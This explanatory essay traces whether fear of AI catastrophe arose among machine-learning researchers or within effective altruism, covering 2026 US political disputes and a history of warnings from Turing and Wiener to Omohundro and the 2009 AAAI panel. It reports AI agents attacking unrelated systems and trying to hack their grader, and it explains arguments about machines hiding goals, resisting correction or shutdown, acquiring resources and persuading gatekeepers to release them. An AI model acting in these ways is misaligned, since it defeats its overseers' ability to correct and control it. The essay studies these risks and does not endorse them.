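# Worry about AI catastrophe among machine-learning researchers and in effective altruism: where it came from and whether one depends on the other

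## What is the argument about, and who are the two groups?

Many scientists who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction. So do many members of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement dating from about 2009 that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. EA donors have funded much of the research on this danger, and some EA members do such research themselves. Critics say the movement manufactured the worry. Others say AI researchers came to it on their own, by looking at what they were building. In September 2026 the disagreement became an issue in US national politics.

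### The campaign of September 2026

The month's events began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, after three years on the research that makes large models capable. Duncan (2026) quotes his parting note in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long essay hostile to the online circles where much of the talk of AI doom grew up. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt."

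Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, then common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, then whatever coordination proves possible with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once.

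His rivals Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to a timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

President Donald Trump responded on Monday 14 September by calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on Truth Social. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he likened the idea to warnings about climate change and blamed efforts to limit the technology on a "SICK conspiracy", a phrase ABC News also quoted in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

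His officials identified the conspiracy as effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised and a caption promising that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). The government had a policy reason as well as a cultural one, since it feared that slower American development would let China catch up. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) adds that it also worried about the stock market,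 which AI companies had been holding up.

The following week a memo began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, attributed it to an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also wrote about veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds", and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". The memo is anonymous political persuasion written with Trump in mind, so it is a good record of the accusation but poor evidence that the accusation is true.

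Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, has called EA "not a theme of the organization". The Amodeis' denials cover only how they describe themselves, however, and Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep links between the company and the movement through its staff and early funders.

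The charge was older than the campaign. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of EA billionaires who he said had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sets out Sacks's argument. He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt, and who traces much of their money to a few donors. He also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans, and said "propaganda money" explained the difference.

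The polling is too weak to support that claim. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the presence of EA donors, and the question was about AI's benefits and harms in general, of which extinction is at most one. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about EA and whom Roytburg interviewed, made a similar objection. He said that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt's map is better evidence, though Roytburg points out that hundreds of groups can share a vocabulary without coordinating. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down".

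By September 2026 Sacks, no longer czar but still advising Trump, had a second explanation. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules in their own favour, here by getting the government to burden smaller competitors. The idea that companies with a product find the alarm useful does not fit easily with his earlier explanation, that donors with an ideology bought it. Both could be true of different people, but proving one would not prove the other.

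### What the worry is

People use "AI doom" loosely, for claims about harms of very different severity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Most disasters fall short of that. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one in the incident might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe, but people could recover from it. He added that the possible damage keeps growing as the systems get stronger.

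Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Arguments about extinction mostly concern superintelligence. AGI matters to them as a likely step towards it, since a machine that can do a scientist's job can also do AI research.

The usual argument that such a machine would be dangerous concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Engineers do not write out a modern system's goals line by line. They train it by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, and the system may learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Agents that attack their own grader are a mild example. Suppose a superintelligence has learned a goal somewhat different from the intended one. People who noticed would try to correct it, which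 would stop it from reaching the goal it learned, so it has a reason to hide the difference or resist. If it is much more capable than they are, they may fail, and they may not get another try.

Every step of the argument is open to dispute. Sceptics can doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, that training would give an AI system goals that it would defend, or that engineers would still miss the problem after years of watching weaker systems misbehave. People can also accept the whole argument and still oppose slowing down, as Amodei did for years. He writes that the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

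Amodei does not accept the label "doomer" either. In January 2026, he used "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", and he urged people to avoid both. Eight months later, Trump's allies were portraying him as the face of doomerism.

### Who the two groups are

The machine-learning (ML) research community consists of people at universities and companies who publish or build in machine learning and related fields. Machine learning, in which programs improve by training on data, is the method behind nearly all current AI. Membership depends on a person's work rather than their opinions, so a researcher who thinks extinction talk is nonsense belongs as fully as Coxon does.

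Effective altruism is a movement that people join because of what they value. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which criticises the movement, quotes its website as describing a community that aims to find "the best ways to help others". Forlini traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals were early causes, and AI became a major one later. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left and the average age was about 32, which helps to explain why critics target it.

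Many effective altruists moved from charity to AI through longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. On that reasoning, even a small cut in the chance of extinction can matter more than a great deal of good done today. Critics find this a strange way to rank human needs. But the worry about AI does not depend on longtermism, because someone with no views about future generations could still object to an event that would kill everyone now alive.

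A third group, the rationalist community, is often overlooked. It grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. It shares many members and ideas with EA, but it has its own founders, and its central interest is clear thinking rather than charity. Some critics see little point in separating the two. Mathur describes the label "TESCREAL", which the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023 to tie rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism to four older currents of futurist thought, including transhumanism. How much of the worry a critic can attribute to EA depends partly on whether the critic separates EA from rationalism. For example, an idea that Yudkowsky published before EA existed came from the broader movement that Torres and Gebru describe, but not from EA itself.

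The ML community and EA overlap because people who believe that AI may be the most important technology ever built, for good or ill, often go to work on it. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A doctoral student might publish on neural networks, give away a tenth of her income and hold a grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. She would be an ML researcher, an effective altruist and a grant recipient at once, and her worry about AI could be attributed to either the movement or the field, depending on how she is classified.

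An EA tie is a documented link to the movement, and it comes in three grades: calling oneself an effective altruist, working for an EA organisation, and taking a grant from an EA funder. Taking a grant is by far the weakest sign of belief. The same list of grants could include a professor who had worried about AI for a decade and took EA money because nobody else was offering any, and a student who had never considered the subject until an EA group offered a fellowship.

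The overlap has also brought EA the opposite criticism from the White House's. Officials there think EA holds back the AI industry, while Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

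### Four questions in one

The "pipeline" in the adviser's phrase could mean a flow of ideas, recruits, publicity or money. The phrase therefore combines at least four claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

The first question is who originally argued that machines might outgrow human control, which dated texts can answer. A text printed before 2009 cannot have come from effective altruism, although its author may have joined or inspired the movement later. The texts need careful reading to separate stories about rebellious robots from arguments about why a capable machine would resist correction. Being first also doesn't prove influence, since a warning that nobody read cannot explain why anyone worries today.

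Explaining adoption means asking why a particular researcher came to take the risk seriously when they did. The best evidence is what researchers wrote or said at the time, followed by their later recollections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, Amodei recalls moving from biology to AI in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medicine, soon seeing that the technology would bring serious risks, and working on those risks by 2016. Others can check these dates against his papers. But he says only that he "quickly came to understand" the danger, not whom he was reading and talking to. He was also writing in November 2026, two months after a White House memo had placed him at the foundation of EA, so he had good reason to leave EA out of the story. Such an account can be tested against letters, early talks and colleagues' memories.

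A worry can begin in one place, persuade experts in another and reach the public through a third. Press coverage, lobbying records, testimony, open letters and repeated polls record its spread to voters and governments. Most of the accusations made in 2026 concern this spread. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a premeditated effort, through political action committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups, to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Some Trump allies had already asked whether Humans First, which campaigned for government approval of powerful models and was backed by Steve Bannon and other Trump loyalists, was "astroturf", or a moneyed interest posing as a grassroots movement. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, they were suspicious because effective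 altruists had been involved in its beginnings. Even if entirely true, these claims would establish who carried the message to Washington, but not who had convinced Coxon or Altman that it was right. Campaigns also don't always work as intended. Forlini found that hostility to AI apparently grew after the administration began its attacks on EA, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

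Funding is the easiest of the four to document, because grant databases and tax filings record who paid whom, how much and when. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, traced such payments to Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Weiss-Blatt had earlier put the total from EA-linked donors at more than $1 billion. That total covers efforts to study the risk as well as efforts to reduce it, so it can include both laboratory experiments and lobbying campaigns, and Sacks's charge of propaganda fits only part of it. The dates of grants are more useful than the totals for judging whether money influenced researchers. If a researcher had shown no interest in the risk before her first EA grant, the money may have drawn her in, but if she had already been publishing warnings for years, it paid for work on a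 belief she already held.

A fifth question is whether the danger is real, and answering the other four would not settle it. The fact that some wealthy donors take a risk seriously does not show that the risk is real, and, as Adelstein told Roytburg, it also "isn't an argument against it".

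## Who warned about dangerous machine intelligence before effective altruism began?

The main arguments for worrying about AI were all in print before effective altruism existed. Between 1951 and 2008, at least nine writers gave reasons why machines might escape human control. They included mathematicians, a philosopher, a novelist and a few people who worked on AI. AI researchers generally took little notice, and when a panel of 25 prominent ones considered the matter in 2008 and 2009, its chairs reported that its members were sceptical overall.

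### Butler and Turing

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin among the Machines*, which argued that machines were evolving and would eventually make people "the inferior race". He recommended destroying them all. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) lists the essay first in its chronology of early ideas about AI catastrophe. Lukeprog was the screen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Butler reasoned by analogy with natural selection and didn't explain how a machine could think, so he gave later engineers little reason to share his fear.

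Alan Turing, who had laid the mathematical foundations of computing and broken German ciphers during the war, did have such an account. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme whose regular panellists were Manchester academics, including the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In it, Turing described how machines might learn from experience. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another BBC talk that year, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He did not explain why a machine would take control or what it would do afterwards. Turing never published the first talk, and he died three years later.

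### Wiener and the wrong objective

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied much of what Turing had left out. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He presented his argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published an adapted version in May 1960.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by arguing, against popular belief, that a machine can produce something nobody put into it. His example was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each position by weighing factors its programmer had chosen, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and it adjusted the weights by checking which ones had gone with past wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the programmer with a strategy he had not chosen.

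Wiener next argued that a machine does not have to be more intelligent than people to escape their control, because it may finish a task before they understand what it is doing. People cannot use an off switch until they know that something is wrong. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener then argued that a fast machine that followed its instructions literally could do harm before anyone knew to stop it. He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realized he should have stopped it. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national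 survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot stop in time, they need to be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Nearly all of this is still part of the case for worry today. The agents that tried to hack their own grader in 2026 were seeking a high score in a way nobody wanted, which is the same fault as in the bottle factory, but in a more capable system. Wiener assumed that people know what purpose they have put into the machine, but with modern training they may not. He was also less specific about extinction than later writers. The worst outcome he worked through was the ruin of a nation, although he wrote that Butler's catastrophe, "the dominance of the machine", was coming nearer as machines improved.

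Arthur Samuel of IBM, the machine-learning pioneer whom the checkers program had beaten, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a fair answer to the idea of a machine with a rebellious will, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its owner specified.

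Samuel did allow one exception. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, reports his view that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck also interviewed or quoted researchers who expected far more from the machines. Marvin Minsky of MIT, whom Burck listed with the optimists, foresaw an era that might be "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". So some leading researchers accepted that machines would overtake people but did not draw Wiener's conclusion.

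Wiener had a large audience outside the field. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely that danger "if we don't take a realistic attitude". *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a history of that decade's debates, opens with the *Science* article. Samuel was never persuaded, and in comments he drafted on Wiener's work, he called the later warnings "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" (Samuel, 1981).

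### Good and the intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where they discussed intelligent machines. IBM later asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network (a program loosely modelled on brain cells, which learns by adjusting the connections between its units). In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In lines that lukeprog quotes, Good said that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

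The step-by-step version appeared in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
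4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People then need invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat notes that people who quote Good's passage usually drop the proviso. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Good, writing during the Cold War, hoped the machine would solve problems people could not.

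The weak step is from the third to the fourth. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount, and shrinking gains can go on forever without passing a fixed limit. Good (1962) had considered a ceiling three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach a human baby, and only a little more to reach "the baby Newton". People would educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling would prevent this, but he offered no proof.

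Good guessed that it would all happen by 1978. In the 1965 paper he still thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The dates were badly wrong, which gave anyone who remembered them some reason to discount the next forecast. He was more accurate about method, expecting the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", as the leading systems of 2026 do. The core of his argument is also still in use. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his first reason was that AI systems were helping to build their successors.

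By 1970 Good had more detailed worries about control. He argued that people might not be able to simply switch off the power, because the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its "motivation", as they should with politicians. He proposed an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

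Computer specialists had a chance to hear Good. His 1965 paper grew partly out of a talk he gave in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in *Good 1964*, a post on the flyingpenguin site. Stanley Kubrick also consulted him for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* on History of Information. But in *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, the earliest organisation devoted to the problem dates from 2000. Good grew more pessimistic, and in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that the word "survival" in the sentence about human survival should perhaps be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking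 over.

### Vinge and Joy take the idea to a wider public

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. Vinge credited Good and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used the word "singularity" in conversation in the 1950s. Von Neumann seemed to have meant ordinary technical progress, though, while Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity.

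Vinge's main addition on safety was to argue against relying on confinement. He compared the confined machine to a person locked in a house, with only limited contact with the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The argument extends Wiener's point about speed to a machine that uses its advantage against its keepers. Futurists and novelists took up the Singularity with enthusiasm, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned it into a prediction of abundance and longer life.

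Kurzweil's optimism helped to alarm Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In April 2000 *Wired* published Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. The essay was very widely read for an article of its kind, and it drew rebuttals from technologists who thought he had underrated society's ability to adapt. Joy was a distinguished software engineer, but he had not worked on AI, and intelligent machines were only part of his subject.

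### The Singularity Institute and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted Good's intelligence explosion to happen and hoped to start it safely, not to slow AI down. Over the decade, the institute's emphasis moved towards preventing an unfriendly AI.

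In his 2001 book-length paper, *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to design goals that would stay benevolent while a machine rewrote itself. He also tested Vinge's argument on volunteers in 2002 and 2005, playing an AI confined to a text channel while another person played its gatekeeper. In all three games in the chronology, the gatekeeper let him out. Three games between people, with no published transcripts, are little evidence about machines, but they suggest that some people who are confident they would refuse can be persuaded. In a 2008 chapter for an academic book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could destroy humanity without hostility, because it had other uses for the matter people are made of.

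Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, gave the subject much of its academic vocabulary. (Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.) His 2002 paper defined and catalogued existential risks, including badly programmed superintelligence. He gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator. A 2003 paper introduced a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the Earth, and then more of space, into paperclip factories. The example illustrates how a machine could be superb at pursuing an absurd goal without its intelligence causing it to change that goal. Bostrom developed these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

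Before 2009 he and Yudkowsky had few readers among AI researchers, and their support came from elsewhere. *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key early funders, and describes safety work from 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism.

### Omohundro and Legg

Steve Omohundro had better credentials in the field, having been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois and done research in machine learning. His 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence, explained why a machine with a harmless goal might behave dangerously.

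Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games and which can predict the results of its actions. Such a robot has a reason to improve its own software, because that would help it win, and to stop its designers from giving it a different goal, because it would then win fewer games. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself or make copies. More computers, energy and money would let it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, even if they belong to someone else. Nobody programmed these aims. They are instrumental, meaning that they serve almost any final goal, and he called them drives because he expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

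Omohundro's argument is the source of the step in today's argument where a machine resists correction. Good came close in 1970 when he described what a machine that chooses its own operators might do, but Omohundro showed how such behaviour follows from having any goal at all. His reasoning assumes a machine that plans far ahead and pursues consistent goals. A program that answers one question and then stops would gain little from extra computers, and a system with a jumble of habits might show these tendencies only weakly. People still disagree about how closely current AI systems resemble Omohundro's chess robot.

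Shane Legg reached the same territory from mathematics. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which he wrote in Switzerland under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and simpler ones count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. For the question of risk, the notable thing is what the formula omits. It measures how well an agent gets what it is after, and it contains no term for whether anyone else would want that. Legg's last chapter drew the consequence. A machine with a very high score would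 have something close to absolute power, he wrote, and people should prepare for it in advance.

### What the AI association's panel concluded

By 2008 these ideas were prominent enough that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the field's professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), Horvitz said, "Sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement or assessment." He cited "the rising voice of the technorati" and compared talk of the Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

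AAAI lists 25 panel members, counting the two chairs. They included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Sebastian Thrun, all leading figures in machine learning or robotics, and the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. None of the nine writers was on the panel. The association asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", along with economic, legal and ethical questions. It named Good, Vinge and popular films as sources of the concern. Three groups worked by email and phone for several months before the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the hazards of gene-splicing in 1975.

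Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the outcome that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, which described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that had studied control wanted researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs offered little explanation themselves, remarking only that AI had made relatively graceful progress and that researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. The report is excellent evidence of what eminent researchers believed in 2009, but it contains almost no argument against Good or Omohundro.

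Panel members still wanted more research on verifying what complex systems would do, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood. They also foresaw malicious software that would learn about people and organisations and then secretly take damaging actions. Mitchell said he went in thinking Joy and Kurzweil "were far off in their predictions" and came out wanting to speak up, mainly about the mass collection of personal data.

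One panel member, David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, held a view much nearer to Good's, and he chaired the group on control. Lance Fortnow, a fellow computer scientist, reported a conversation with him in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly builds a better version of itself. He said that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Fortnow did not report him as predicting a disaster. Still, the panel's members evidently disagreed sharply about how capable machines would become, despite their "overall" scepticism.

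### A tradition, or remarks that outsiders collected?

This record complicates both the claim that the worry came from EA and the claim that it is computer science's own long-standing concern. How much of the record came from inside AI depends on how strictly one counts.

| Writer | Main occupation | Worked in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Mathematician and computing pioneer | Yes |
| Wiener | Mathematician, founder of cybernetics | Borderline |
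| Good | Statistician | Borderline: assessed the Perceptron for IBM |
| Vinge | Mathematics and computing teacher, novelist | No |
| Joy | Software engineer and executive | No |
| Yudkowsky | Self-taught writer and theorist | Borderline: sought to design an AI |
| Bostrom | Philosopher | No |
| Omohundro | Computer scientist | Yes |
| Legg | AI researcher | Yes |

Three of the nine worked in AI on a strict count, and six on a generous one. These counts also depend on the selection, which follows a canon that Muehlhauser and others in the Singularity Institute's circle helped to assemble, and which leaves out several insiders. Edward Fredkin of MIT spoke in the 1970s about how hard it is to give smarter machines goals that match our own. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", although he thought people should build them anyway. In a 1984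 afterword to a Vinge story, Minsky, whom *Fortune* had counted as an optimist, warned about servants that carry out our wishes in ways we failed to foresee. Stuart Russell's AI textbook of the 1990s also had a passage on the danger.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues for continuity, writing that such concerns "are as old as the field itself" and tracing the present safety community to both cybernetics and transhumanism. Earlier writers did influence later ones. Good knew Turing and began his 1962 essay with him, Vinge cited Good, and so did Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues when they explained the Singularity Institute's purpose in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But they did not form a research tradition. For forty years after Wiener's article, nobody in AI built a programme on his problem, no line of students worked on it, and Good's association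 never met. Wiener's own influence seems to have lapsed entirely for a time. In 2013 the LessWrong writer Jonah Sinick thought the overlap between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking worth pointing out, which suggests that Yudkowsky's readers had not learned the argument from Wiener.

Selman recalled in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings in 2009 "came from outside AI" and that the panel found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear.

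Computer scientists and mathematicians therefore had most of the ideas first. The organised effort began outside those fields after 2000, when transhumanists and philosophers took up the same arguments and made a continuing project of them. That project began before EA and later helped it.

Some people reached similar conclusions with no apparent help from either group. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes, and the Singularity Institute's successor later judged his analysis "intellectually independent" of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Posner described a different mechanism from theirs, in which machines become self-aware and reconsider their goals.

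By 2008 the outsiders and researchers in the field had begun to meet. Omohundro had spoken at the Singularity Institute's annual summit in 2007, and the institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a prize for his research. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. So a founder of a leading AI company had written about his worry in his doctoral thesis before effective altruism had its first organisation, though with some encouragement from transhumanists.

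## How did effective altruism come to take up AI risk?

Effective altruists got their arguments about AI from people who had been making them before the movement existed, mainly Nick Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle in the United States. Some of the movement's founders took them seriously from the beginning, but poverty was the leading cause among early members. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the movement's largest fund, declined for years to recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. He changed his mind between 2013 and 2015, partly because he had expected AI researchers to have a good rebuttal and couldn't find one.

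### Oxford, New York and LessWrong

Toby Ord met Bostrom in 2003, soon after both arrived in Oxford, and later wrote that he thought Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk the day they met. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, traced this and many similar connections in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). By 2007 Ord was working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and that year he proposed Giving What We Can on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Bostrom helped to make Giving What We Can's first logo.

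The organisation itself had nothing to do with AI. Its members' donations were meant "to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first year after its formal launch in 2009, 64 people joined and together pledged $21 million, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*.

In February 2011 William MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good and is named after the number of hours in a working life. The two groups needed a name for a joint parent charity. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, recalls a shortlist that included Rational Altruist Community and Big Visions Network. Seventeen people voted that December, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. They meant the name only for the legal entity, but the phrase "effective altruism" spread, helped by a 2013 TED talk by the philosopher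 Peter Singer.

Readers of MacAskill's post found earlier uses of the phrase. Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and a page on "EffectiveAltruism" had appeared in 2003 on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that people often reinvent phrases by accident and that saying he coined this one might give him too much credit.

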